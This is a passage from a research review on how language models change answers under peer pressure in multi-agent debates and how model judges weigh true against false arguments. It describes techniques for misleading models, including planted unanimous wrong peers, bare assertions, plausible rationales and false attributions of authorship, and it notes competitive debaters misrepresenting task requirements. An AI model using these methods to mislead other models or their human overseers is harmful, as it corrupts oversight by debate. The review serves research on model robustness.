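In these prompts, the peer's stated record did not depend on the quality of its argument, so a false claim of reliability would presumably have worked as well as a true one.

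### Changes that precede the agent's reasoning

The letter probabilities also show when an agent's preference changes. In about half to two thirds of the answer changes that Batra and colleagues examined in debates, the new answer already had the highest probability before the agent wrote any reasoning. This was less common when agents reconsidered alone.

A third to half of the changes emerged while the agent was reasoning. For the rest, an explanation that credits a peer's argument may not describe what caused the change.

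Batra and colleagues ran two checks on Qwen's early choice. Inserting neutral filler as long as the agent's own reasoning moved the result by only 2.5 points, but inserting reasoning that Qwen had written about a different question shrank the gap between debate and reflection from 43.0 points to 4.6. The early choice seems to be a leaning that other text can displace.

### Six peers who all agree

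None of these experiments compares harmful and beneficial flips under equal pressure. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, tried to do so by planting both wrong and right majorities. They gave 2,500 multiple-choice questions to four small open models. Each model answered alone, then answered again after reading the answers of six invented peers. The peers had names but gave no reasons for their answers, such as "I would go with (B)".

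The six peers' answers came in three combinations: all correct, all the same randomly chosen wrong answer, or a mix of three correct answers and three different wrong ones.

| Model | Correct answers lost (%), mixed → all wrong | Wrong answers corrected (%), mixed → all correct |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1 → 95.5 | 55.6 → 98.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8 → 79.6 | 44.0 → 59.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7 → 61.3 | 24.4 → 39.9 |
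| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5 → 18.4 | 3.2 → 5.0 |
| All four | 15.6 → 62.9 | 32.7 → 51.5 |

Compared with the mixed group, unanimous wrong peers raised the harmful flip rate by 47.3 points, while unanimous correct peers raised the beneficial flip rate by only 18.8 points. Qu and colleagues conclude that models are much easier to mislead than to correct. For Mistral-7B, however, the beneficial rate rose more than the harmful rate.

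#### The choice of baseline

The mixed group favors correct answers, because a correct agent has three supporters in it and a wrong agent has at most one. Agents in this group therefore tend to keep correct answers and already fix many wrong ones, so a unanimous group can raise the harmful rate more than the beneficial rate. Qwen2.5-7B followed a unanimous group almost every time, whether the group was right or wrong, but its harmful rate rose by 91.4 points and its beneficial rate by only 42.6, because it had already corrected 55.6% of its wrong answers with the mixed group.

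The size of the increase also varies between experiments. In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu showed small open models a tally of their peers' votes. The models made about 2.2 times as many harmful flips when the panel was unanimously wrong as when it was mixed. Qu and colleagues found a factor of four in their experiment.

If we compare only the unanimous groups, without the baseline, the rates are 62.9% and 51.5%. The gap between harm and benefit is then 11.4 points, instead of the 28.5 points between the two increases.

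#### What counts as a flip in each direction

Part of the remaining gap comes from the definitions. A correct agent makes a harmful flip by moving to any other option, but a wrong agent makes a beneficial flip only by reaching the one correct option. When all six peers were right, 52.7% of wrong answers became correct and another 19.9% changed to a different wrong answer that no peer had given. In total, agents left 72.6% of their wrong answers when six peers gave the correct one, and 63.9% of their correct answers when six peers gave a wrong one. (These figures include prompts that gave one peer a role such as "team leader", so they differ slightly from the table.)

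Some of these changes may have little to do with the peers' answers. Llama and Mistral still changed about 44% of their answers when all six peers said only that they were unsure.

Comparing only agents that began with a wrong answer tests whether models switch more readily to correct answers than to wrong ones. Across the four models, they did not. These agents switched to their peers' unanimous answer in 52.7% of cases when it was correct and in 56.8% when it was also wrong.

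Qu and colleagues offer two explanations for the imbalance. First, the peers in their experiment gave no reasons, so a wrong majority could make an agent doubt a correct answer, but a correct majority didn't help it solve the problem. Second, the questions that an agent initially got wrong were probably harder. The first explanation is incomplete, because an agent can copy an answer letter without solving anything, and these agents copied wrong letters at least as readily as correct ones. The second could also predict the opposite effect, since an agent may be more willing to defer when it finds a question hard.

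Role labels had small effects when Qu and colleagues gave one to a single peer in a unanimous group. Harmful flips rose from 62.9% to 65.0%, and beneficial flips from 51.5% to 54.0%. In another test, they increased the number of labelled peers from one to five, and switches to the labelled peers' answer rose by about 30 points when it was correct and 28 when it was wrong. But the unlabelled peers always took the opposite side, so five labelled peers also formed a five-to-one majority, and the increase can't be attributed to the labels alone.

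### The same pressure without a speaker

Hu and Qu (2026), two of the three researchers, later repeated the comparison with a baseline that contains no peer answers in *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker*. They used the same pool of questions and six open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They had each model answer a question, inserted either a neutral instruction or six lines that asserted an answer, and then had the model answer again.

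| Text between the two answers | Correct answers lost, if the text was wrong or neutral | Wrong answers corrected, if the text was correct or neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Request to double-check | 10.3% | 7.6% |
| Six neutral reminders | 19.7% | 9.6% |
| Six assertions with no speaker | 66.5% | 63.1% |
| Six named peers | 66.8% | 63.4% |
| Panel of experts | 79.4% | 78.4% |

Six named peers raised harmful flips (right to wrong) by 56.5 points and beneficial flips (wrong to right) by 55.8 points compared with a request to double-check, so the imbalance almost disappears. Compared with six neutral reminders, which make the prompt longer without proposing an answer, the peers raised harmful flips by 47.1 points and beneficial flips by 53.8, so the imbalance reverses.

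Hu and Qu planted the wrong option that the model itself rated most likely, whereas the earlier experiment had used a random one. This change should make the wrong answer more tempting. With random wrong answers and no speaker, the models lost 60.7% of their correct answers. They corrected slightly more of their wrong answers, 63.1%, when the assertions were right. The set of models and the method of reading their answers also changed, so the baseline may not account for the whole difference between the two studies.

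The anonymous assertions had the same effect as named peers, so these flips don't require group pressure. In a smaller test on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, a single line stating a wrong answer, with no speaker, overturned 91.6% of correct answers. One named speaker overturned 51.3%, and six different speakers overturned 62.7%. When the six lines named an option that didn't exist, the harmful flip rate was only 15.2%, which suggests that the effect depended on the models having an answer they could adopt.

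The expert panel raised both rates compared with anonymous assertions, by 13 and 15 points. Hu and Qu attribute most of the harmful increase to the sentence introducing a panel of professors, because the word "expert" alone had a much smaller effect. This smaller effect is broadly consistent with Batra and colleagues' finding that status had a weak effect in two of their three models.

### Comparison with the GPT-4o debates

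The two studies mostly measure different things, although the conclusion of Qu and colleagues sounds like the opposite of Hao and colleagues' result for GPT-4o. In that result, beneficial adoption exceeded harmful adoption by 8.75 points after adjustment for peer support, but the advantage came entirely from agents with at least one supporter. In the unanimous opposing groups that Qu and colleagues planted, the agent had no supporter. For unsupported agents, Hao and colleagues also found more harmful adoption than beneficial (68.4% against 60.1%).

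Where the correct answers come from also matters. In the debates of Hao and colleagues, all five agents were copies of GPT-4o, so a correct peer was a sign that the model could sometimes solve the question. A wrong agent with a correct peer may often have been close to the right answer already, which probably makes beneficial flips more likely when copies of one model debate. Qu and colleagues planted six correct peers on every question, including questions that the model might never have solved, so a correct peer was no sign that the agent was close to the right answer.

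The models in Qu and colleagues' main experiment also had to reply with only a letter and a confidence score, whereas the GPT-4o agents wrote out their reasoning before answering. When Qu and colleagues asked their models to reason briefly in both rounds, the harmful flip rate with six wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 36.5%, and the beneficial flip rate with six correct peers fell from 52.7% to 32.5%. The gap between the two rates narrowed from 11 points to 4.

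## True arguments against confident false ones before a model judge

In the experiments with planted messages, the model already had an answer when it read the case for a different one. In another design, two debaters argue for different answers, one true and one false, and a *judge* model that has not answered the question reads both cases and picks an answer. The judge has no earlier answer to switch from, so researchers measure how often it picks the false one.

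Whether an agent flips depends on how strong its peer's case is and how firmly it holds its own answer. In *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs* (Tan, Chin and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on MMLU-Pro was only 27.32% under sustained misleading persuasion, which reflects both factors. A judge has no answer of its own to defend, but it may still lean toward one side. If it would pick the false answer on 30% of questions without hearing the debate, and the false side wins 30% of debates, the arguments have not raised that side's win rate.

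### A neutral truth against a forceful falsehood

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether sharks can get cancer (they can). The same model played both debaters and the judge. One debater received the correct answer and explained it in a neutral tone. The other received a wrong answer and defended it forcefully, with emotional language and no expression of doubt. Neither could reply to the other. The judge read both texts in random order, picked the one it considered correct and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

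Agarwal and Khanna gave both debaters the same word limit, which they varied from 30 to 300 words. They tested five open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters: a small Llama 3.2, Mistral 7B, Granite 3.2 8B, Phi-4 14B and a 14B Qwen.

#### The two override rates

The *persuasion override rate* (POR) is the share of questions on which the judge picks the false answer. The *confidence-weighted persuasion override rate* (CW-POR) gives more weight to verdicts in which the judge is confident:

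CW-POR = (sum of confidence over the wrong verdicts) / (sum of confidence over all verdicts)

The confidence in each verdict is the judge's own rating divided by 5, multiplied by a probability. That probability is the larger of the model's relative probabilities of ending its response with "Answer A" or "Answer B". In the paper's example, a rating of 4 and a probability of 0.92 give 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736.

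Suppose a judge decides five debates. It picks the true answer three times, with confidence 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the false answer twice, with confidence 0.7 and 0.5. The POR is 2/5, or 40%. The CW-POR is 1.2/3.5, or 34%, because the judge was less confident on average when it was wrong. If the wrong verdicts had been the two with confidence 0.9 and 0.8, the CW-POR would have been 1.7/3.5, or 49%.

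The weighted rate can also be written as

CW-POR = POR × (average confidence when wrong / average confidence overall)

Confidence affects CW-POR only in relative terms. If two judges are wrong equally often, one that always reports a confidence of 0.9 gets the same CW-POR as one that always reports 0.2. A high CW-POR can therefore come from an unsure judge that is often wrong, although Agarwal and Khanna treat it as a sign that the judge is sure of its mistakes.

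#### Results by model and word limit

For most models, the CW-POR was lowest when arguments were limited to between 90 and 120 words. Mistral's rate rose again with longer arguments, and Llama's and Granite's were higher again at 300 words, while Phi-4's stayed comparatively low and steady. Agarwal and Khanna suggest that very short arguments give the judge too little detail to tell the answers apart, and that long ones leave more room for emotional language.

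The judges Llama and Qwen became less confident in their wrong verdicts as the texts grew longer, but they still picked the false answers. Phi-4 rated its confidence fairly high even when it was wrong. Most models had a higher CW-POR on ordinary questions than on those meant to be tricky, but Mistral and Qwen had a lower one.

Debaters always argued for the true answer in a neutral voice and for the false one in a forceful voice, so these results can't show that forceful language makes the judge reject true answers. They also don't show which answer the judge would choose if both sides were forceful. The judge may have responded to the tone. It may also have believed the misconception before reading either argument, in which case the false argument didn't change its mind. Asking the judge to choose between the two answers without any arguments would have shown how often it already believed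 the misconception.

### Varying truth and style separately

To separate the effect of an answer's correctness from the effect of its style, an experimenter has to present both true and false answers in every style. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) describes such a test set, in which GPT-4o rewrote correct and incorrect answers to express certainty or uncertainty.

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports a similar experiment on 14 models that can judge images as well as text. The models judged correct and incorrect answers, either alone or with an explanation. On average, adding a plain explanation to an incorrect answer lowered its rejection rate by 12.7 percentage points. Step-by-step reasoning lowered the rate by 13.8 points, and deliberately persuasive text lowered it by 12.5, no more than a plain explanation did.

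Plausible explanations even reversed confident verdicts. Of the wrong answers that judges had labelled "definitely incorrect" without an explanation, they accepted 36% to 39% when a plausible explanation was added, but only 10% when the added text didn't support the answer. As with the planted rationales, apparent support made judges more likely to accept the answer. In Agarwal and Khanna's debates, the presence of an argument for the falsehood may therefore have mattered more than its emotional language. The comparison is indirect, because the multimodal judges assessed single answers and didn't read an opposing argument.

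Tone sometimes matters. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), a false claim in a note caused more errors when it was worded assertively than when it was hedged, by 16 points without a rationale and 27 points with one. The two findings are compatible if expressing doubt weakens a false argument but adding rhetoric to a plain one has little effect. However, the second experiment used a single model, which was answering questions rather than judging debates.

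Some evidence also suggests that judges respond to the substance of an argument. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) tested models as judges of legal cases. Two copies of the same model, GPT-4o or GPT-5.1, argued against each other, but only one received a summary of the arguments from the original case. That copy won more often in all eight pairings of advocate and judge. The effect was small, and it was statistically significant in only one pairing.

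A debater's own beliefs may matter too. In debates on subjective questions, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that models were more persuasive when they defended positions they already held, even though their arguments for the opposite positions tended to be rated higher in quality. On factual questions, this would favor the true answer when the debater knows it and the false answer when the debater shares the misconception.

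### Two debaters who both argue to win

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reports a result much more favourable to truth. Judges answered questions about science-fiction stories without seeing the stories. Two copies of GPT-4-Turbo, which had the full text, argued opposite sides, one for the right answer and the other for the most tempting wrong one. Both were told to win and could quote from the story. A program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

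The debates ran for three rounds, with at most 150 words per argument. For comparison, the researchers tested a *consultancy*, in which the judge questioned a single adviser who argued for the right answer in half of the cases and the wrong answer in the other half.

| Judge | Accuracy without help | With one adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

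The false answer therefore won 24% of the debates before the model judge. This is the same kind of rate as the POR, although the questions and the debaters' instructions were very different. A model judge that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed more than half the gap between guessing and reading the story.

#### How persuasiveness affected accuracy

To make the debaters more persuasive, Khan and colleagues generated up to 32 versions of an argument and kept the one that another model considered most likely to convince a judge. This selection didn't use the correct answers. They then ran a tournament among 20 debaters and gave each one Elo ratings, as in chess, with separate ratings for arguing the right answer and the wrong one. If the debater on the true side has a rating d points higher than its opponent, its chance of winning is

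1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating advantage of 100 points gives a debater a 64% chance of winning, and an advantage of 200 points gives a 76% chance. Debaters had higher ratings when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for more persuasive debaters. In debates between two copies of the same model, judges were therefore more accurate when that model was more persuasive.

With a single adviser, by contrast, more persuasive advisers lowered the judge's accuracy, because persuasiveness helped them more when they argued for the wrong answer. Greater persuasiveness raised accuracy only when an equally persuasive opponent defended the right answer.

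#### What favoured the truth

The right answer had better evidence, and the judge could rely on some of it. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and considered unambiguous. Compared with debates where the debaters could both argue and quote, the judge's accuracy was lower when they could argue but not use the quotation tool, and higher when they could only quote. So the debaters' own words helped the false side even in this experiment.

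The judge also started without a misconception, since its 48% accuracy on two-option questions is about what guessing would give. But a judge on TruthfulQA may already favor the false answer. Some of the debaters also argued badly for falsehoods and often conceded, so Khan and colleagues had them defend the most tempting wrong answer.

Longer debates did not help the model judges. GPT-3.5-Turbo, a weaker judge, became significantly less accurate after two rounds, while GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy stayed high. When human judges chose the wrong answer, it was most often because the debater arguing for the true answer had made a weak case, usually by choosing poor quotations.

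### Incentives to win and incentives to agree

Competition doesn't always bring out the truth, despite the success of these debates. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025; presented at ICML 2026) uses game theory to explain why.

They model an ideal judge that updates its odds after each message. Suppose the judge starts 70% sure of an answer, which is odds of 7 to 3. If a message is three times as likely when that answer is true as when it is false, the odds become 21 to 3 and the judge is 87.5% sure. If the message is equally likely either way, the judge stays at 70%.

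A debater rewarded only for winning has a reason to make the same confident case whether it is right or wrong. If both debaters do so, their messages contain no information about the truth. An ideal judge then does best to ignore the debate, so its accuracy does not change. Game theorists call this a *babbling equilibrium*, because neither debater can gain by changing its behaviour alone. A real judge may become less accurate, because the confident messages can mislead it.

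This is a worst case, and competitive debates can also settle into a pattern where the messages are informative. Chen and colleagues regard Khan and colleagues' result as an example. Verified quotations may help explain that result, because a debater arguing for the false answer can claim anything, but an exact-match check catches invented quotations.

Debaters that seek agreement can keep true arguments from reaching the judge. If one debater notices that a solution violates a requirement but drops the point because the other doesn't accept it, the judge never learns of the violation. Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal judge can't do better with only the points both sides accept than with the full transcript, and does worse if the discarded points would sometimes have changed its verdict.

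They propose a third format, *collaborative debate*, in which each debater supplies evidence the other has missed and acknowledges the other's correct points. In their theory, this format ranks first, consensus-seeking second and competition last. However, the order is partly due to their definitions, which measure competition by the equilibrium that is worst for the judge and the other two formats by the one that is best.

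#### Debates about errors in GPT-4's responses

Chen and colleagues then tested the formats on the task of deciding whether a GPT-4 response contained an error. They report an F2 score, which combines *precision*, the share of reported errors that are real, with *recall*, the share of real errors that the judge reports:

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The score counts recall more heavily. The table shows the average over three tasks. The first model in each pair also served as the judge.

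| Debaters | Better debater alone | Competitive | Consensus-seeking | Collaborative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B | 82.20 | 56.44 | 84.99 | 86.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4o-mini | 82.20 | 80.22 | 85.50 | 86.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-R1 | 82.20 | 24.89 | 79.17 | 82.05 |
| Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 | 81.70 | 57.04 | 81.59 | 84.73 |

In every pair, competitive debate did worse than the better debater alone. The first two rows have the same two debaters, but the competitive score is almost 24 points higher when Llama is the judge. The result evidently depends on the judge as well as on the incentive to win.

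The low scores came mainly from a sharp fall in recall. When a response contained a real error, the debater who denied it often won. But F2 gives no credit for correctly recognising a response without errors, so a judge that leaned toward "no error" regardless of the truth would score badly. If 60% of responses contained errors, a judge that always reported an error would get an F2 of 88. The scores therefore show that competition made judges miss errors, but not that false arguments were generally more persuasive than true ones.

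The competitive format was also at a disadvantage because it required a debate even when both models had initially agreed, which forced one of them to argue against its own view. The collaborative format skipped those cases. Skipping them in the competitive format too raised its scores, but they remained below the collaborative scores for every pair.

The transcripts fit the theory fairly well. Competing debaters often misrepresented the task's requirements and made overconfident claims, and an independent rater found the largest share of contradicted claims in their debates. Debaters seeking consensus mostly repeated each other. They did better than either model alone when the two models were about equally good, but a stronger model sometimes gave up a correct judgment to agree with a weaker one. When the two models initially disagreed, the outcome was largely unrelated to which one was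 right.

### Newer judges without a hidden text

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on questions where the debaters had no private source. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement about a little-known scientific or technological development, such as mirror life, and another copy defended a false one. Both had the same instructions and three turns of up to 100 words, so the design did not tie either side to a particular style. The judges chose a statement both before and after the debate, which provides the baseline that Agarwal and Khanna's experiment lacks.

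| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. GPT-5.2 must have corrected more than a third of its wrong choices. Gemma must have abandoned at least a third of its right ones, which left its accuracy near chance. The five larger models still rejected the false statement in most debates, but most of these models would have rejected it almost as often without the debate.

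Human judges of these debates improved from 41.3% to 57.6%. However, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) found in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* that arguing for the truth was more persuasive than arguing for a falsehood only when people were already very confident.

#### Judges with instructions to believe a falsehood

Carro and colleagues also gave some judges a false general belief about the topic in their instructions. Claude Sonnet 4 judges with a false belief chose the true statement in 13.13% of cases before the debate and 8.08% afterwards. GPT-5.2 fell from 16.67% to 5.56%, although it had improved when it judged without such instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.54% to 20.2%. A model that keeps a false belief from its prompt may be following instructions rather than being persuaded by the false argument.

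The same caution applies to panels of judges. The judges read a debate, discussed it, and gave new verdicts. Some had true beliefs in their instructions and others had false ones. In panels of three Claude Sonnet 4 judges, those in the minority abandoned a correct answer in 25.8% of cases and adopted the correct answer in 17.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%.

In panels that mixed Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT and Gemini models, minority judges corrected wrong answers more often than they gave up correct ones, the reverse of the pattern in uniform panels. In panels of three, they corrected wrong answers in 25.8% of cases and gave up correct ones in 18.7%. In panels of seven, the figures were 27.8% and 11.1%. The difference between mixed and uniform panels was statistically significant only for the larger panels.

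Carro and colleagues suggest that incorrect views may be more persuasive when all the judges are copies of one model, or that judges with false beliefs may stick to their instructions more firmly. The isolated GPT-4o agents in Hao and colleagues' debates showed a similar imbalance without such instructions, although the correct and wrong agents did not face the same choices.

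## Stubbornness, stated confidence and argument length

Researchers use "confidence" both for the tone of a peer's message and for how firmly an agent holds its own answer. An agent's confidence in its answer can mean either the certainty it states or the probability it assigns to that answer.

### Three meanings of confidence

In the invented debate about the price of a coat, agent B might write in a challenge that a 20% cut and a 20% rise "clearly" cancel out. The word "clearly" makes the challenge sound confident, whether or not the claim is right. Agent A might state its certainty by writing that the price is "probably" $192. Researchers measure stated certainty by counting hedges such as "perhaps" or by asking the agent to rate its certainty.

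A language model also computes a probability for each possible answer before it writes one. If A's probability for $192 is 95%, the word "probably" understates it. The other models see only what A writes, but researchers can also see the probability if the model's developer makes it available.

These three quantities may not rise and fall together. An agent can hedge about an answer it considers highly probable, and a peer can argue forcefully for an answer it considers improbable.

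### Correct answers under a written counterargument

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran et al., 2026) measured how often seven models abandon a correct answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. It used 2,052 questions from across MMLU. In one session, a model wrote an argument for a wrong option in exactly one, three, five or ten sentences. In a new session, the model answered the question normally. If it was right, it then read the argument, which the prompt introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice, and answered again. The models ran with reasoning modes switched off.

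The table shows the share of correct answers that each model abandoned. The last column shows the results when the prompt also included a statement that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session.

| Model | One sentence | Ten sentences | All lengths, no author named | All lengths, marked as the model's own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.1% | 96.8% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
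| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.6% | 79.3% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 61.4% | 71.9% | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 36.3% | 45.8% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 25.1% | 21.3% | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 23.4% | 20.7% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 19.1% | 15.7% | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The models' flip rates differed by up to 80 percentage points. Within the Qwen family, larger models were more stable, but Llama-3.3-70B flipped almost twice as often as the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B. The rate also varied by subject, averaging 20.9% across models in elementary mathematics and 80.8% in moral disputes. Arithmetic is easier to check than a moral argument, and some official answers in ethics are open to dispute.

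These rates probably overstate how often models were persuaded. The question in the prompt, "Given this new reasoning, what is then the correct answer?", may suggest that the answer should change. There was also no reflection control, so some flips might have happened even without an argument.

The experiment covers only switches from right to wrong answers. Qwen3.5-35B may have kept its answers because it recognised bad arguments, or because it rarely changes any answer. An experiment to distinguish these explanations would also have to show the same model good arguments against its wrong answers.

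#### Arguments written by other models

Nikeghbal and colleagues also swapped the ten-sentence arguments between models. On average, arguments written by other models were about as effective as a model's own (48.6% against 50.2%). The model being challenged accounted for 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and the model that wrote the argument accounted for 12.0%.

Llama-3.1-8B, the easiest model to sway, wrote the least effective arguments. They swayed the other six models in 24% of cases, compared with at least 57% for arguments by GPT-5.1, Gemma-4-26B or Qwen3.5-35B. About 14 points of that gap would arise even if all the arguments were equally good, because each average excludes the author as a target and Llama's therefore leaves out the model that gives way most often. The rest of the gap suggests that models that are harder to sway also write more persuasive wrong arguments. In a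 mixed team, a strong agent that is wrong could do more damage than a weak one.

A model's willingness to write wrong arguments is distinct from its tendency to be persuaded by them. Llama-3.1-8B refused to write 41.3% of the arguments, the highest share of any model, but changed its answer in response to nearly all of those it did write. GPT-5.1 refused only 0.1% and kept most of its answers.

### Hedged answers and confident arguments

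Nikeghbal and colleagues studied the wording by counting words and phrases from fixed lists. The first answers that models later abandoned were longer than those they kept and contained more hedges relative to their length. An agent's stated certainty before a challenge therefore helps predict whether it will flip.

Wrong arguments that failed to persuade contained more confident language, such as "clearly" and "undoubtedly", than those that succeeded.

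Both results are correlations and could arise even if the wording had no effect. A hard question may lead a model to write a long, hedged answer and also make that answer easier to overturn. In that case, deleting the hedges would leave the model just as likely to flip. The comparison also pools models with different styles, so one model that writes long, hedged answers and flips often can create the association for the whole sample.

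Differences in writing style between models could also explain the result on confident arguments, because most models were reading arguments they had written themselves. If GPT-5.1 writes "clearly" more often than Llama-3.1-8B and also changes its answer less often, confident arguments will seem less persuasive even if the word has no effect on the reader.

The arguments also varied little in how confidently they were worded, because every author had instructions to commit fully to the wrong option and to avoid words such as "however" and "although". The comparison is between confident arguments and even more confident ones, so it does not conflict with the finding in *Position Matters More Than Channel* that a false claim caused more errors when worded assertively than when hedged.

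The counts are rough. The list of hedges includes "but", "while" and "may", which models also use to compare four options. The program searched for strings of letters rather than whole words, so it would find "but" inside "distribution".

The pattern is even stronger in responses written after the challenge. When models gave up the correct answer, their responses contained about six times as many phrases such as "upon reconsideration" as when they kept it. Models wrote longer responses when they kept the answer, about 1,800 characters compared with 1,150. These differences add little evidence about what causes models to switch, because a model that has changed its answer will naturally say so, and one that disagrees with an argument has to explain why.

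### The probability behind an answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, used the model's own probabilities and varied what the model could see. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, answered 2,000 two-option questions about the latitude of cities and was right about 75% of the time. The researchers adjusted the probabilities to match how often the model was right on other questions of the same kind.

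The model then received advice attributed to a fictitious second language model. The prompt gave this adviser's accuracy as a figure between 50% and 100%. The adviser agreed with the model, disagreed with it or gave no answer. The model's first answer was either visible in the conversation or replaced by "xx". Combining these options gave 36 versions of every question.

Gemma changed its first answer in 13.1% of cases overall when that answer was visible, compared with 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer. Showing Gemma its first answer also raised its confidence in that answer by about 21 percentage points, although this added no new information. Kumaran and colleagues call this a *choice-supportive bias*.

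#### Too much weight on disagreement

Opposing advice had the reverse effect. To judge whether the model overreacted, Kumaran and colleagues compared it with an ideal reasoner that treats the advice as independent evidence. If the reasoner gives its answer probability p and an adviser with accuracy a disagrees, its new odds are

p / (1 − p) × (1 − a) / a

Suppose a model is 80% sure of its answer, and an adviser that is right 70% of the time disagrees. The odds that the model is right fall from 4:1 to 12:7, so it is still about 63% sure and keeps its answer. In general, the model should switch only if the adviser's accuracy (a) is greater than the model's initial confidence (p).

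Gemma switched much more readily when it couldn't see its first answer.

| Stated accuracy of the adviser | Confidence above which an ideal reasoner keeps its answer | Confidence above which Gemma kept its answer more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 77% |
| 60% | 60% | 92% |
| 70% | 70% | 96% |

The adviser in the top row is right half the time. On a question with two options, that is no better than guessing, so its answer contains no information. Gemma still usually switched unless it was at least 77% sure.

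On average, opposing advice changed Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice had close to the right effect (1.10 times). In the example above, a drop 2.58 times the ideal size would take the model's confidence from 80% to about 37%, so it would switch answers. The imbalance was similar in GPT-4o (2.44 and 1.08) and larger in Gemma 3 27B (3.40 and 1.26).

If this also holds when several peers write at once, one supporter would not offset one equally reliable dissenter. The experiment had only one adviser, so it doesn't test that case.

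#### Visible answers under opposing advice

In most debates, an agent sees its own previous answer and its peers' disagreement, so the two biases work against each other. The next table covers only cases with opposing advice. Its last column shows how far the model's final confidence in its first answer was from the ideal.

| Model | Answers changed, first answer hidden → visible | Confidence relative to the ideal, hidden → visible |
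|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 85.0% → 39.2% | −30.0 → +8.6 points |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.8% → 39.2% | −33.8 → +0.7 points |
| GPT-4o | 87.9% → 83.8% | −31.2 → −25.0 points |

For the two Gemma models, the biases roughly cancelled on average. GPT-4o remained far too ready to give way. Without advice, it changed a visible answer in only 0.7% of cases, but a single dissenting adviser raised this to 83.8%. The same model can therefore look extremely stubborn or extremely pliable, depending on whether anyone disagrees with it. (GPT-4o answered a harder version of the questions, because it scored 93% on the original ones.)

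Further tests on Gemma narrowed down the cause of the choice-supportive bias. In one, the researchers asked the model which of two numbers was even, then replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model changed this planted answer in 74.5% of cases, compared with 8.8% for its own answers, so it was not simply copying whatever answer it saw. In another test, the researchers told the model that the visible first answer came from a different language model. The bias disappeared, and the model changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones.

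Debating agents rarely receive advice like that in this experiment, which was only an answer letter with a stated accuracy. The results also combine right and wrong first answers, so h and b can't be calculated from them. But when one right and one wrong first answer are picked at random, Gemma's probability is higher for the right one 88% of the time. An agent that changes its answer only when its probability for that answer is low would therefore make a larger share of its changes from wrong to right than one that changes answers at random.

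### Text marked as the agent's own

The test with the other model's answer suggests that the answer's apparent author is what matters. Batra and colleagues examined this inside a debate. They took prompts that showed an agent its own previous response and a peer's opposing one, and swapped the two texts so that each response appeared under the other agent's name. They also moved the agent's slot from the end of the prompt to the beginning, in case position mattered.

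| Model | Gain for the text marked as the agent's own | Effect of position |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | +0.749 logits | −0.019 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +1.086 | +0.024 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | +1.302 | −0.032 |

The gains multiply the odds of the favoured answer by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7. If a model had given the peer's answer 20% of the two answers' combined probability, it would now give it 35%, 43% or 48%, so none of these shifts alone would make the agent switch answers. Ownership mattered more than describing a peer's track record as strong instead of poor in Qwen and Llama, but less in Gemma. Because the exchange relabels both texts, each gain combines the effects of adding the agent's own name to one answer and removing it from the other.

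In the last column of the results from Nikeghbal and colleagues, the same tendency works against a correct answer. Telling models that they had written the wrong argument themselves raised the flip rate in all seven, by 7.1 points on average and by 18.7 points in Qwen3.5-4B. The statement was true, but it left out that the researchers had instructed the model to defend that option, so a model could easily have taken the argument for its honest earlier view.

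An agent that can see its own correct answer tends to keep it, but the same agent gives extra weight to a mistaken argument under its own name. Its attachment to its own text therefore protects a correct answer only as long as the text supports that answer. The identity of the other agents may also matter. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), a study of how conformity depends on identity in groups of models, reports that fabricated agreement among peers can steer a model's answers.

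### Argument length and content

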